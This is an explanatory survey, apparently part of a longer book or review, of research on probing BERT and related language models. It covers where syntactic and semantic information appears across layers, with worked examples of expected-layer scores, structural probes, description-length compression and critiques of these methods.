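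The probe uses learned weights to combine the vectors of a span's tokens into one vector, which it passes to a two-layer network. It has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must come from BERT. The probe is given the boundaries of each span, so the constituents task tests whether it can identify a phrase's type, which is easier than finding the phrase.

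### From mixing weights to an expected layer

For each task, the probe learns a weight for every layer and works on the weighted sum, called the scalar mix:

hᵢ = γ Σ s(ℓ) hᵢ(ℓ), with s = softmax(a)

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the vector of token i at layer ℓ, and the sum runs from layer 0 to the last layer. As in self-attention, the softmax turns the learned numbers a into weights that sum to 1, and γ scales the result. The weights are the same for every sentence. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

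centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

A high value means that the probe relies mostly on upper layers, but the task may not need them. If layers 5 to 12 all contain the same useful information, the probe can perform equally well with many different weightings of those layers.

Cumulative scoring addresses this problem. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task, the first on layer 0 alone, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The difference score is the improvement that one more layer brings:

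Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

A layer that only passes on what lower layers already offered should get a difference score of about zero, however well a probe would do on that layer alone. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The table below applies this formula to invented scores for three tasks in a model with four layers.

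| Invented task | Score from layer 0 | Δ(1) | Δ(2) | Δ(3) | Δ(4) | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| C | 70 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.20 |

For task A, the calculation is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 16 = 1.5. Task B has a later average layer, 27 / 12 = 2.25, because its improvements continue up to the last layer. Yet layer 1 brings the largest improvement on all three tasks.

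### The order in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues found that linguistic information appears across BERT-large's layers in the same order as the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline: part of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The position of named entities is less clear than this list suggests, because de Vries and colleagues read the same results as placing them before dependencies.

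The tasks also differ in how many layers of BERT-large contribute to them. For the syntactic tasks, the mixing weights and score improvements are concentrated in a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, which are clearly semantic, the weights are close to even and the scores improve gradually across nearly all 24 layers, so neither task has a particular location in the network.

Tenney and colleagues also followed single sentences through the series of probes. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat". By layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles identifies "toronto" as the one beaten. The probe for named entities first labels "toronto" a place, then switches the label to an organisation (the team) between layers 3 and 7. The entity label therefore changes after the role is settled, even though entities come before roles in the traditional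 order.

In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. Between layers 3 and 5, the labels change to proper noun and organisation, as if "China Today" were a broadcaster. The role probe doesn't label it as the one doing the blacking out until layers 6 to 9. In this example, the changes do follow the traditional order.

These examples show changes in the predictions of separately trained probes, so some of the changes could come from the probes rather than from BERT. The authors still concluded that BERT often revises low-level decisions using higher-level information. A strict pipeline would not allow this, though Niu and colleagues note that the strict pipeline was always a simplification. Pioneers of machine translation deliberately kept ambiguities open from one stage to the next.

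### Whether a high expected layer means a deep task

Niu and colleagues also checked how well the two averages match the pipeline. They numbered the eight tasks in order, from part of speech to relations, and computed the Pearson correlation with each average. It was 0.933 for the expected layer, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0005), but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity (p = 0.44). The study's evidence for the pipeline therefore depends on the expected layer.

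However, the expected layer can rise either because a task improves mostly at high layers or because it improves a little at every layer. If all 24 layers of BERT-large brought equal improvements, the expected layer would be 12.5, the midpoint of the network. A task that improves mainly at low layers would have a much lower expected layer, so spreading its improvements more evenly would be enough to make it look as if it is handled deeper in the network.

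That seems to be much of what happened. The largest difference score is at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for the other two. Niu and colleagues also measured how far each task's difference scores depart from an even spread. This measure correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did (−0.869), with later tasks having flatter scores.

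Niu and colleagues then ranked the 24 difference scores of each task and correlated the ranking with the order of the layers. A coefficient of 1 would mean that improvements shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top, and a negative coefficient would mean that they tend to grow. All eight coefficients are positive, from 0.659 for part of speech down to 0.261 for relations. Coreference (0.428) is even slightly shallower than constituents (0.413) on this measure. They had to read the rankings off unlabelled bar charts because the original study does not print the scores, so small differences between tasks are uncertain.

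They also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. BERT may do more or less processing between layers 3 and 4 than between layers 20 and 21. In the invented example, task C comes slightly before task B (2.20 against 2.25). If layer 4 did twice as much processing as the others and counted as step 5, C would come after B (2.60 against 2.42).

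The objection affects only some comparisons. Task A stays first under any numbering that keeps the layers in order, because it reaches every share of its total improvement at least as early as B and C do. The order of two tasks is in doubt only when one is ahead at some layers and behind at others, and readers cannot tell from the published averages when this happens.

Another problem is that negative difference scores are common, and some are large, even though a probe with one more layer has all the information of the previous probe and should never score lower. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the extra layer introduces distracting features, which lead the probe to overfit its training data. If so, a difference score depends on how well the probe learned as well as on what the layer added.

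The remaining claim is that classifiers stop improving at different depths for different tasks. Improvements on part of speech come mostly in the early layers, while those on relations continue through most of the network. Niu and colleagues argue that this pattern is equally consistent with BERT holding surface, syntactic and semantic information at every depth, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

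### How sentence length changes the ranking

Some of the improvement at later layers may come from the distance between the words a task connects. Coreference often links words that are far apart, whereas a part-of-speech label concerns one word. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested this on BERT-base with all the tasks except part of speech. The researchers reproduced the earlier findings, then sorted the test examples by context length, the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last. As they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations.

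The overall average expected layer can be misleading. Among examples of similar length, dependencies always have a lower expected layer than named entities. But if the test data contains only short named entities (lengths 3 to 5) and only long dependencies (9 or more), dependencies have the higher average, even though BERT is unchanged.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. That is a small part of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the tasks do constrain the result. These mixes are extreme, but even when two tasks were given the same distribution of lengths, which is a fairer comparison, the gap between them grew more than 50-fold for some pairs and shrank by 86% for another. The section on control experiments covers other flaws in edge-probing datasets.

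### A probe that chooses layers and tokens

Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights are the same for every sentence, so they can't show any variation between sentences. GridLoc, the probe that Niu and colleagues built for the ten sentence tests, can measure this variation because it computes its token and layer weights separately for each sentence. At each layer, a small recurrent network takes the vectors of all the tokens as input and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum is one vector per layer. GridLoc then weights these layer vectors and passes their sum to a classifier.

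GridLoc's layer weights distinguished surface features from the rest but did not separate syntax from semantics, as the previous section described. The weights also show that the "best" layer is unstable. For each test, Niu and colleagues recorded which layer received the most weight in each sentence. The standard deviation was more than one layer on six of the ten tests, and it was 2.4 for tense. Retraining the probe from another random starting point also changed the results. On bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 in one run and 0.78 in another, and only the first run had a cluster of sentences at layer 12.

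The choice of token was much more consistent. For most sentences, GridLoc picked the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense:

- For tense, it picked the verb or its ending, such as -ed.
- For subject number, it picked the subject noun or its ending.
- For coordination inversion, it picked the conjunction, such as "and" or "but".
- For sentence length, it picked the [CLS] token.

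Tree depth was the exception, with GridLoc drawing on different parts of speech at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. The pipeline view would place all parts of speech together near the bottom.

GridLoc is also limited because its recurrent network can do some of the analysis itself, and because researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a network's answers. But the fact that its results vary across sentences and runs is a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two layers in any of these studies.

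### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries and colleagues compared BERTje, a 12-layer BERT for Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which Devlin and colleagues trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They tested both on Dutch parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. The tasks came in roughly the same order across the layers as in English. For both models, the mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined, and multilingual BERT always peaked earlier than BERTje.

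Probes for BERTje also gave more weight to layer 0 than probes for multilingual BERT did, except on coreference. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT's word pieces are more ambiguous because many languages share them. A piece that means one thing in Dutch may mean something else in German, so layer 0 alone contains less information about its meaning.

They then examined part of speech with 26 single-layer probes, one for each of the thirteen layers of each model. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words, leaving 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these words, scores for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in later layers, while scores for verbs kept rising for longer than those for nouns.

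The probes' labels for some words changed from right to wrong and back across the layers. For example, the probes for BERTje correctly labelled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective at the lowest layers, labelled it a name at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and labelled it correctly again at the top. Reporting only the best layer for part of speech hides these changes. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining several layers when using BERT's vectors without further training.

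Their results were almost the same on encyclopedia articles and on news, possibly because both datasets use the same annotation scheme. The annotation scheme affects results, as does context length.

### Different theories of semantic roles

Linguists disagree about how to label roles. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes on the same sentences with multilingual BERT. PropBank, which Tenney and colleagues used, numbers the roles of each verb and stays close to syntax. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Recipient. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles, such as Buyer, Seller and Money for buying. In the English data, the probe chose from 5 PropBank, 23 VerbNet or 189 FrameNet labels.

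The probe learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for the participant, such as "gave" and "Mary" in "John gave Mary a book". For the participant, it relied mostly on the same layers as the dependency probe under all the schemes. For the verb, the weights matched those for dependencies with English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet the probe drew on lower layers, the ones that best identify the word itself.

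This makes sense because a FrameNet or VerbNet role depends on the kind of verb. The probe must classify "gave" as a verb of giving before it can label Mary the recipient. But this means the finding that semantic roles come after syntax holds for the verb only under PropBank, the most syntactic of the three schemes.

In German, the PropBank results looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. The German labels came from a corpus annotated with FrameNet. A later project converted these annotations to PropBank's numbering but kept the labels consistent within each situation. The way the labels were made therefore seems to have affected which layers the probe used. The German evidence is weaker than the English, with only about 5,500 examples and an accuracy of 59 to 73%, compared with 92 to 96% in English.

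Proto-roles follow a similar pattern. For properties such as acting deliberately, the classifiers drew mostly on the same layers as syntax when representing the participant, but on no particular layers when representing the verb. Grammatical subjects tend to have these properties, so some of what looks like semantics in such tests may be the classifier detecting subjects.

### Vector length and other models

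Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that a layer's contribution to the scalar mix depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its mixing weight, so the weight alone doesn't measure the layer's influence. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as the others', the probe must give that layer ten times the weight for equal influence. In XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict words in shuffled order, the vectors of layer 0 are far shorter than the rest. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from high weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but the probe may only have been compensating for short vectors.

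The problem is smaller for BERT because its vectors have similar lengths at every layer. It affects the centre of gravity more directly than the expected layer, which depends on scores. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the Dutch and semantic role results, which both rely on mixing weights.

Fayyaz and colleagues went back to probing each layer separately, but with a different measure, minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the correct labels when both sides already have BERT's vectors. The better the vectors predict the labels, and the fewer examples a probe needs to learn this, the shorter the message can be. Compression compares it with a message that makes no use of the vectors:

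compression = N · log₂(K) / description length

N is the number of labels to send, and K is the number of possible labels. A compression of 1 means that the vectors don't help. Dependencies have 49 possible labels, so each label takes 5.6 bits without the vectors. With the vectors from layer 8 of BERT-base, compression is 15.25 and each label takes about 0.37 bits.

| Compression for dependencies | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
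|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.99 | 12.75 | 14.45 | 15.25 | 11.06 |
| XLNet | 5.01 | 13.98 | 14.13 | 13.30 | 7.26 |
| ELECTRA | 6.35 | 11.75 | 14.42 | 16.15 | 13.62 |

BERT's compression peaks at layer 8, the layer where Liu and colleagues' linear probe was best at labeling dependencies, so this information is easiest to extract at the same layer by two quite different measures. XLNet peaks earlier, at layer 6, and loses about half its compression by the last layer. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect words that another network has replaced, peaks at layer 8 like BERT but loses much less afterwards.

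On the tasks that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, linguistic information is on average in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. All three models have twelve layers of much the same kind, so the layers where this information is easiest to extract depend on details of design and training. The layer numbers for BERT therefore do not apply even to closely related models.

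### Syntax and semantics in recent large models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Li and Subramani found a different pattern across layers. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, for a word's inflection (such as singular or plural) and its lexeme (the dictionary word behind the form). Inflection stayed easy to extract throughout, while the lexeme became harder to extract in later layers. In German, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified inflection with 95% accuracy a quarter of the way up the layers and 94% at the top. Accuracy for the lexeme fell from 94% to 65%.

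Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They generated about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, which usually has a different structure.

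Their measure of similarity uses neighbours instead of a trained probe. It tests whether, when the vector for one sentence is closest to that of another, the vectors for their two partners are also close to each other. A score of 1 means that the nearest neighbours always match, and 0 means no relation.

When the researchers joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, similarity between pairs with the same syntax was above 0.7 at every depth. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. So syntax stays prominent while the semantic signal builds up. The results were broadly the same in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, although in Gemma the semantic signal rose earlier and then dipped.

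Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove syntactic and semantic information separately. They got a "syntactic" direction by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and a "semantic" direction by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the semantic direction left syntactic similarity largely intact, but removing the syntactic direction made the vectors of paraphrases less similar.

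Two further tests separated syntax from meaning more cleanly. In the first, a linear probe identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech with 85% accuracy. Removing the semantic direction did not change this accuracy, but removing the syntactic direction reduced it to 10%. In the second, the correct paraphrase was among the three closest vectors for 85% of sentences. This fell to 66% without the semantic direction and rose to 90% without the syntactic one. The tests therefore give conflicting evidence on whether removing syntax damages the representation of meaning.

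These results support part of the pipeline view, since meaning becomes prominent later than syntax. But meaning becomes prominent in the middle layers rather than the top ones, and syntax does not peak first and then decline. The study also used sentences of at most ten words and represented syntax crudely, as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot", although "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "twist". Acevedo and colleagues checked a sample and found that such ambiguities were rare. Still, much of the similarity in the earliest layers could come from individual words and their order, without any analysis of sentence structure.

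## Recovering sentence trees from each layer

The probes described so far predict a label for a word, a pair of words or a sentence. A probe can score well on these tasks even if the layer's vectors don't reflect how all the words of a sentence fit together. Other tests measure whether the sentence's whole tree can be recovered from the vectors.

### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known of these tests. The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. These distances are enough to redraw the tree, since linking every pair of words at distance 1 reproduces it. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for the same distances among a layer's word vectors.

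BERT's vectors contain much besides syntax, so their raw distances are unlikely to match those in the tree. The probe first multiplies each vector by a matrix B, which can stretch some directions and remove others, and then takes the squared distance:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words at the same layer. Training chooses the B that minimises the gap between these values and the true tree distances d_T, added up over all sentences:

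Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The outer sum runs over the sentences, and n is the number of words in each. The probe learns only B, and the same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence.

In the annotation scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, the sentence "The road to Paris flooded" has links between "road" and each of "The", "to" and "flooded", and between "to" and "Paris". "Paris" and "flooded" are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart in the tree. The table gives the true distances, with invented probe outputs in brackets.

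| | road | to | Paris | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.2) | 3 (2.7) | 2 (2.3) |
| road | | 1 (1.2) | 2 (1.9) | 1 (1.7) |
| to | | | 1 (0.8) | 2 (2.1) |
| Paris | | | | 3 (1.5) |

The ten gaps add up to 3.7. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the error for this sentence is 7.4 / 25, or about 0.30.

To turn the outputs into a tree, a program adds links in order of length, shortest first, skipping any that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. Here it links "to" with "Paris" (0.8), "The" with "road" (0.9), "road" with "to" (1.2) and "Paris" with "flooded" (1.5). The last link is wrong, because it makes Paris the thing that flooded. The score is the share of correct links, in this case three out of four. The direction and type of each link don't affect the score.

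Four numbers per word are enough for squared distances to match the tree perfectly. Let "road" be (0, 0, 0, 0), "The" (1, 0, 0, 0), "to" (0, 1, 0, 0), "Paris" (0, 1, 1, 0) and "flooded" (0, 0, 0, 1). "Paris" and "flooded" differ by 1 in three places, so their squared distance is 3, and the other nine pairs also match. Ordinary distances could not match the tree, because "road" would have to lie halfway between "The" and "to" and also halfway between "The" and "flooded", which would put "to" and "flooded" at the same point. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason open, but this limitation of ordinary distances is probably part of the reason.

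### Where trees are easiest to recover

Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on each layer of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs, using hand-parsed newspaper sentences. A second probe used the squared length of each transformed vector to estimate the word's depth in the tree, and so which word is the root. This is more detailed than SentEval's tree-depth test, in which the probe predicts only one number per sentence.

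| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| ELMo, layer 0, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The low score for ELMo's layer 0 shows that the probe cannot recover trees from the words alone. BERT-base beats the untrained LSTM, a stronger baseline, by 20 points. Hewitt and Manning did not run the probe on an untrained BERT, so the table doesn't show exactly how much BERT's training added.

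Accuracy peaks at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layer 15 of 24 in BERT-large, about 60% of the way up in both models, and falls towards both ends. The peaks are not sharp, and Rogers and colleagues describe the best layers as 6 to 9 in BERT-base and 14 to 19 in BERT-large. Those ranges include layers 9 and 17, where Liu and colleagues' linear probe was best at deciding whether two words have a dependency link.

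Recovering the trees also takes relatively few dimensions. When Hewitt and Manning varied the number of dimensions that B could keep, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, found a similar pattern across layers with a different method. They converted each tree into a set of vectors, one per word, and estimated how much information these share with BERT's vectors. For syntax, the shared information fell in the upper layers, especially in BERT-large. For graphs of sentence meaning, it stayed about level across layers, which does not fit the claim that semantics is concentrated at the top. However, word vectors without context shared almost as much information with the meaning graphs, so much of what BERT shares with them may come from single words.

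Hou and Sachan also showed that a simple probe can miss information that is present. They trained classifiers to recover trees from vectors they had made from those trees. A linear classifier scored 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.96. A drop in the structural probe's accuracy at the upper layers could therefore mean that the tree is still there in a form that no single matrix can extract.

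A probe may also learn about English trees from its training data. Researchers have tried to avoid this by extracting trees without training a probe, for example by masking one word and measuring how much this changes BERT's vector for another. *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined that method. On a standard set of newspaper sentences, the method's trees scored 42.1 out of 100 for matching the correct constituents, while a fixed rule that always splits off the first word of what remains scored 39.8. The extracted trees resembled the rule's trees (56.1) more than the correct ones. With a trained network, the researchers did find important syntactic information in BERT, but not enough to reproduce complete trees.

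### Rebuilding a layer's vector from words and positions

Jawahar and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. Instead of extracting a tree from BERT's vectors, they tried to build those vectors out of words and positions, and checked which description of the positions worked best. They used a tensor product decomposition network, a method that McCoy and colleagues had published the same year. It approximates a layer's [CLS] vector like this:

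ĥ = W Σᵢ (A fᵢ) ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fixed vector for word i from BERT's input layer, and rᵢ is a learned vector for the word's position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so the same word contributes differently in different positions. A and W are learned matrices that adjust the sizes of the vectors.

The researchers chose in advance what counts as a word's position. In the tree scheme, the position is the path from the top of the sentence's constituent tree down to the word. In "The road to Paris flooded", a parser would first split off "flooded", then separate "The road" from "to Paris", and finally "to" from "Paris", so the path to "Paris" is left, right, right. The table shows how each scheme would describe "Paris" and gives the average squared error at six of the twelve layers.

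| Scheme | Position of "Paris" | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0034 | 0.0058 | 0.0179 | 0.0428 | 0.0305 |
| Right-to-left | 2 | **0.0004** | **0.0032** | 0.0060 | 0.0203 | 0.0486 | 0.0339 |
| Both directions | 4 and 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0053 | 0.0079 | 0.0201 | 0.0453 | 0.0334 |
| Bag of words | Same for every word | 0.0006 | 0.0039 | 0.0066 | 0.0221 | 0.0507 | 0.0348 |
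| Tree | Left, right, right | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | **0.0055** | **0.0155** | **0.0363** | **0.0278** |
| Random tree | A path in a random tree | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 0.0063 | 0.0214 | 0.0486 | 0.0340 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT implicitly uses a tree-based scheme. Their results support this only from layer 5 upwards, where the tree scheme has the lowest error at every layer. In the first four layers, counting words from the right does at least as well as any other scheme.

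The margins are also modest, and Rogers and colleagues call them very small. At layer 12, the tree scheme's error is 9% lower than that of left-to-right order (0.0278 against 0.0305). The advantage ranges from 5% at layer 5 to 15% at layer 10. Left-to-right order alone achieves much of the tree's improvement over a bag of words. At layer 12, switching from a bag of words to left-to-right order lowers the error by 0.0043, and switching from that to the tree lowers it by another 0.0027.

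The random trees, which serve as a control, describe positions in the same way as the real trees but do worse than left-to-right order from layer 5 upwards. The advantage of the real trees must therefore come from their structure, not just from a richer set of positions.

These errors can't show which layer is most tree-like. The tree scheme's error is about 70 times larger at layer 10 than at layer 1, but squared error depends on how much the vectors vary. If one layer's numbers vary twice as much as another's, an equally good approximation has four times the error. The problem is severe for the [CLS] token, whose vector at layer 0 is identical for every sentence, so any scheme could reproduce it perfectly. The tiny errors at layer 1 probably mean that the vectors still vary little there. A fair comparison between layers would divide each error by the variance of that layer's vectors. Comparing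 two schemes at the same layer, as in the percentages above, avoids the problem.

Jawahar and colleagues also drew a dependency tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from the attention weights of one head in layer 2, with "are" supplied as the root. The tree correctly linked "keys" to "are". But this is a single example, and Rogers and colleagues cite a study in which no BERT head yielded full trees, even when the root was supplied.

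### Swapping words and phrases

In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) rescaled every dimension of every layer of BERT-base to have the same mean and spread before comparing layers, a correction that Jawahar and colleagues did not apply to their errors. They then rearranged the words of a sentence, put the resulting vectors back in the original word order and measured how far the vectors had moved.

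Swapping two phrases changed the vectors less than swapping two stretches of the same length that were not phrases. Swapping two neighbouring words changed the vectors more when the words belonged to different phrases, and more still when they were further apart in the tree. This effect of tree distance grew stronger from layer to layer. In untrained models, the size of the change was about the same at every layer.

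The experiment uses no probe, so its results can't come from a classifier that learned to parse. Unlike in the structural probe's results, the effect of tree structure keeps growing after the middle layers. The two findings are compatible because the swaps measure how strongly phrase structure affects a layer's vectors, while the probe measures how easily a matrix can recover the tree from them.

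### Sentences made of nonsense words

On ordinary text, a probe may be able to link words without using syntax. In a sentence about a dog, a bone and chewing, the words' meanings suggest most of the links. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words in parsed English sentences with made-up ones that had suitable endings. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on the new sentences.

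The study tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. It trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on normal sentences, using the best layers of each model. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of matrix as the structural probe but is trained to get the final tree right instead of every distance between words.

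All the scores fell. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, but BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used word vectors without context.

For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

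The baseline is strong because the task is fairly easy. There are n^(n−2) ways to connect n words into a tree, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are far more common than others. If the probe also had to predict the direction and type of each link, the same sentence would have more than a billion possible trees.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the lower scores may come from the probes, which had never seen nonsense words in training. A fairer test would train them on nonsense sentences too. However, Goldberg's agreement test showed that BERT's own predictions also get worse on nonsense. Part of the apparent syntax in the structural probe's scores therefore comes from word meaning, but the experiment can't show how much of the rest reflects what BERT represents.

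### Long distances and misleading nouns

Hewitt and Manning suggested that a tree encoded in distances could explain subject–verb agreement, because a verb is closer to its subject in the tree than to any attractor. Hewitt's companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), illustrates this at layer 16 of BERT-large with four sentences containing a growing number of attractors. The subject and verb stayed close together in all four, although the trees contained other mistakes.

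A larger test gave worse results. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained the structural probe and a newer version, the polar probe, on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The polar probe also predicts the direction and type of each link. The researchers tested both probes on ordinary text and 80,000 artificial sentences.

The probes were much better at linking words that are close together. In sentences without attractors, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. The probes also did worse on links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten they did no better than the raw distances between vectors.

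The distance between a subject and its verb affected the probes' performance more than how deeply the pair was nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested pair but also the closest together, and the probes found such pairs more easily than the outer ones.

One misleading noun could produce a wrong tree. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which uses context on both sides of a word, than in the two newer models.

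The probe also did worse when the two nouns had the same number, as in "the keys to the cabinets". The opposite happens in agreement tests, where attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) cause the errors. A difference in number helps the probe because it rules out one of the two nouns as the subject.

How predictable a word was from its context made little difference. This is compatible with the Jabberwocky results, because even an unexpected word in ordinary text has a meaning that a probe can use, whereas a made-up word does not.

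Despite these failures, both probes recovered far more links than a baseline based on word order. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes favour nearby words partly because most links in the training data connect neighbours. The restriction to a single matrix, or the models themselves, could also contribute to this bias. BERT's high accuracy in Goldberg's test suggests that it often has access to the subject even where a distance-based probe would pick the wrong noun. Causal tests, covered under control experiments and interventions, can address this more directly.

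### How often researchers find syntax in the middle layers

The broadest check on these results is a 2026 review of 337 articles by Graichen and colleagues. Of these articles, 56 used probes and reported where in the model syntactic information was easiest to extract, most often the middle layers. The studies usually describe syntax as stronger there rather than absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues take this as evidence for a gradual, overlapping change across layers over a strict pipeline.

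Of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Some of that success may reflect publication bias, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Success rates were similar for every kind of syntax, even though the models' own performance varies a good deal from one kind to another. This is further evidence that a good probe score is a weak indicator of how well a model handles a construction.

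Graichen and colleagues point out that the border between "middle" and "upper" layers is vague. Jawahar and colleagues call layer 8 of BERT-base one of the higher layers when discussing agreement, while Rogers and colleagues count good agreement results at layers 8 and 9 as evidence for the middle layers. Tallying such descriptions can show that syntax is rarely easiest to extract at the very bottom or top, but the descriptions are too imprecise to resolve differences of two or three layers.

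The literature is also narrow. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 58% of the results come from BERT and its variants. The agreement among the 56 studies is therefore better evidence about how BERT handles English than about language models in general. Even for BERT, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 56 independent studies, because many of the studies probe the same published weights, often with sentences from the same few collections.

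## Clustering phrases at each layer

Jawahar and colleagues clustered chunks of text by the similarity of their BERT vectors at each layer, then checked whether the clusters matched the chunk types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and half as good at layer 12. They concluded that the lower layers capture information about phrases and that this information is gradually diluted in the higher layers. Most studies that recover sentence trees from BERT, by contrast, get their best results from the middle layers.

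### The experiment

Peters and colleagues designed the original experiment, using 3,000 random chunks and 500 other spans from the CoNLL-2000 data. They plotted the spans' vectors from the first layer of an LSTM, and chunks of the same type appeared close together. Jawahar and colleagues asked whether this also holds for BERT, and added a numerical score for each of BERT-base's twelve layers. Their published code, *interpret bert*, takes the spans from the CoNLL-2000 training file, which contains 106,978 chunks of newspaper text.

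Each span's vector concatenates the vectors of its first and last tokens, their product and their difference, as in Peters and colleagues' method. If a chunk has only one token, its first and last vectors are the same, so their difference is a zero vector. Most prepositional chunks have only one token, and Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz note that most chunks that introduce a subordinate clause do too. The span vector therefore contains a clue to the chunk's type at every layer, regardless of what BERT has learned.

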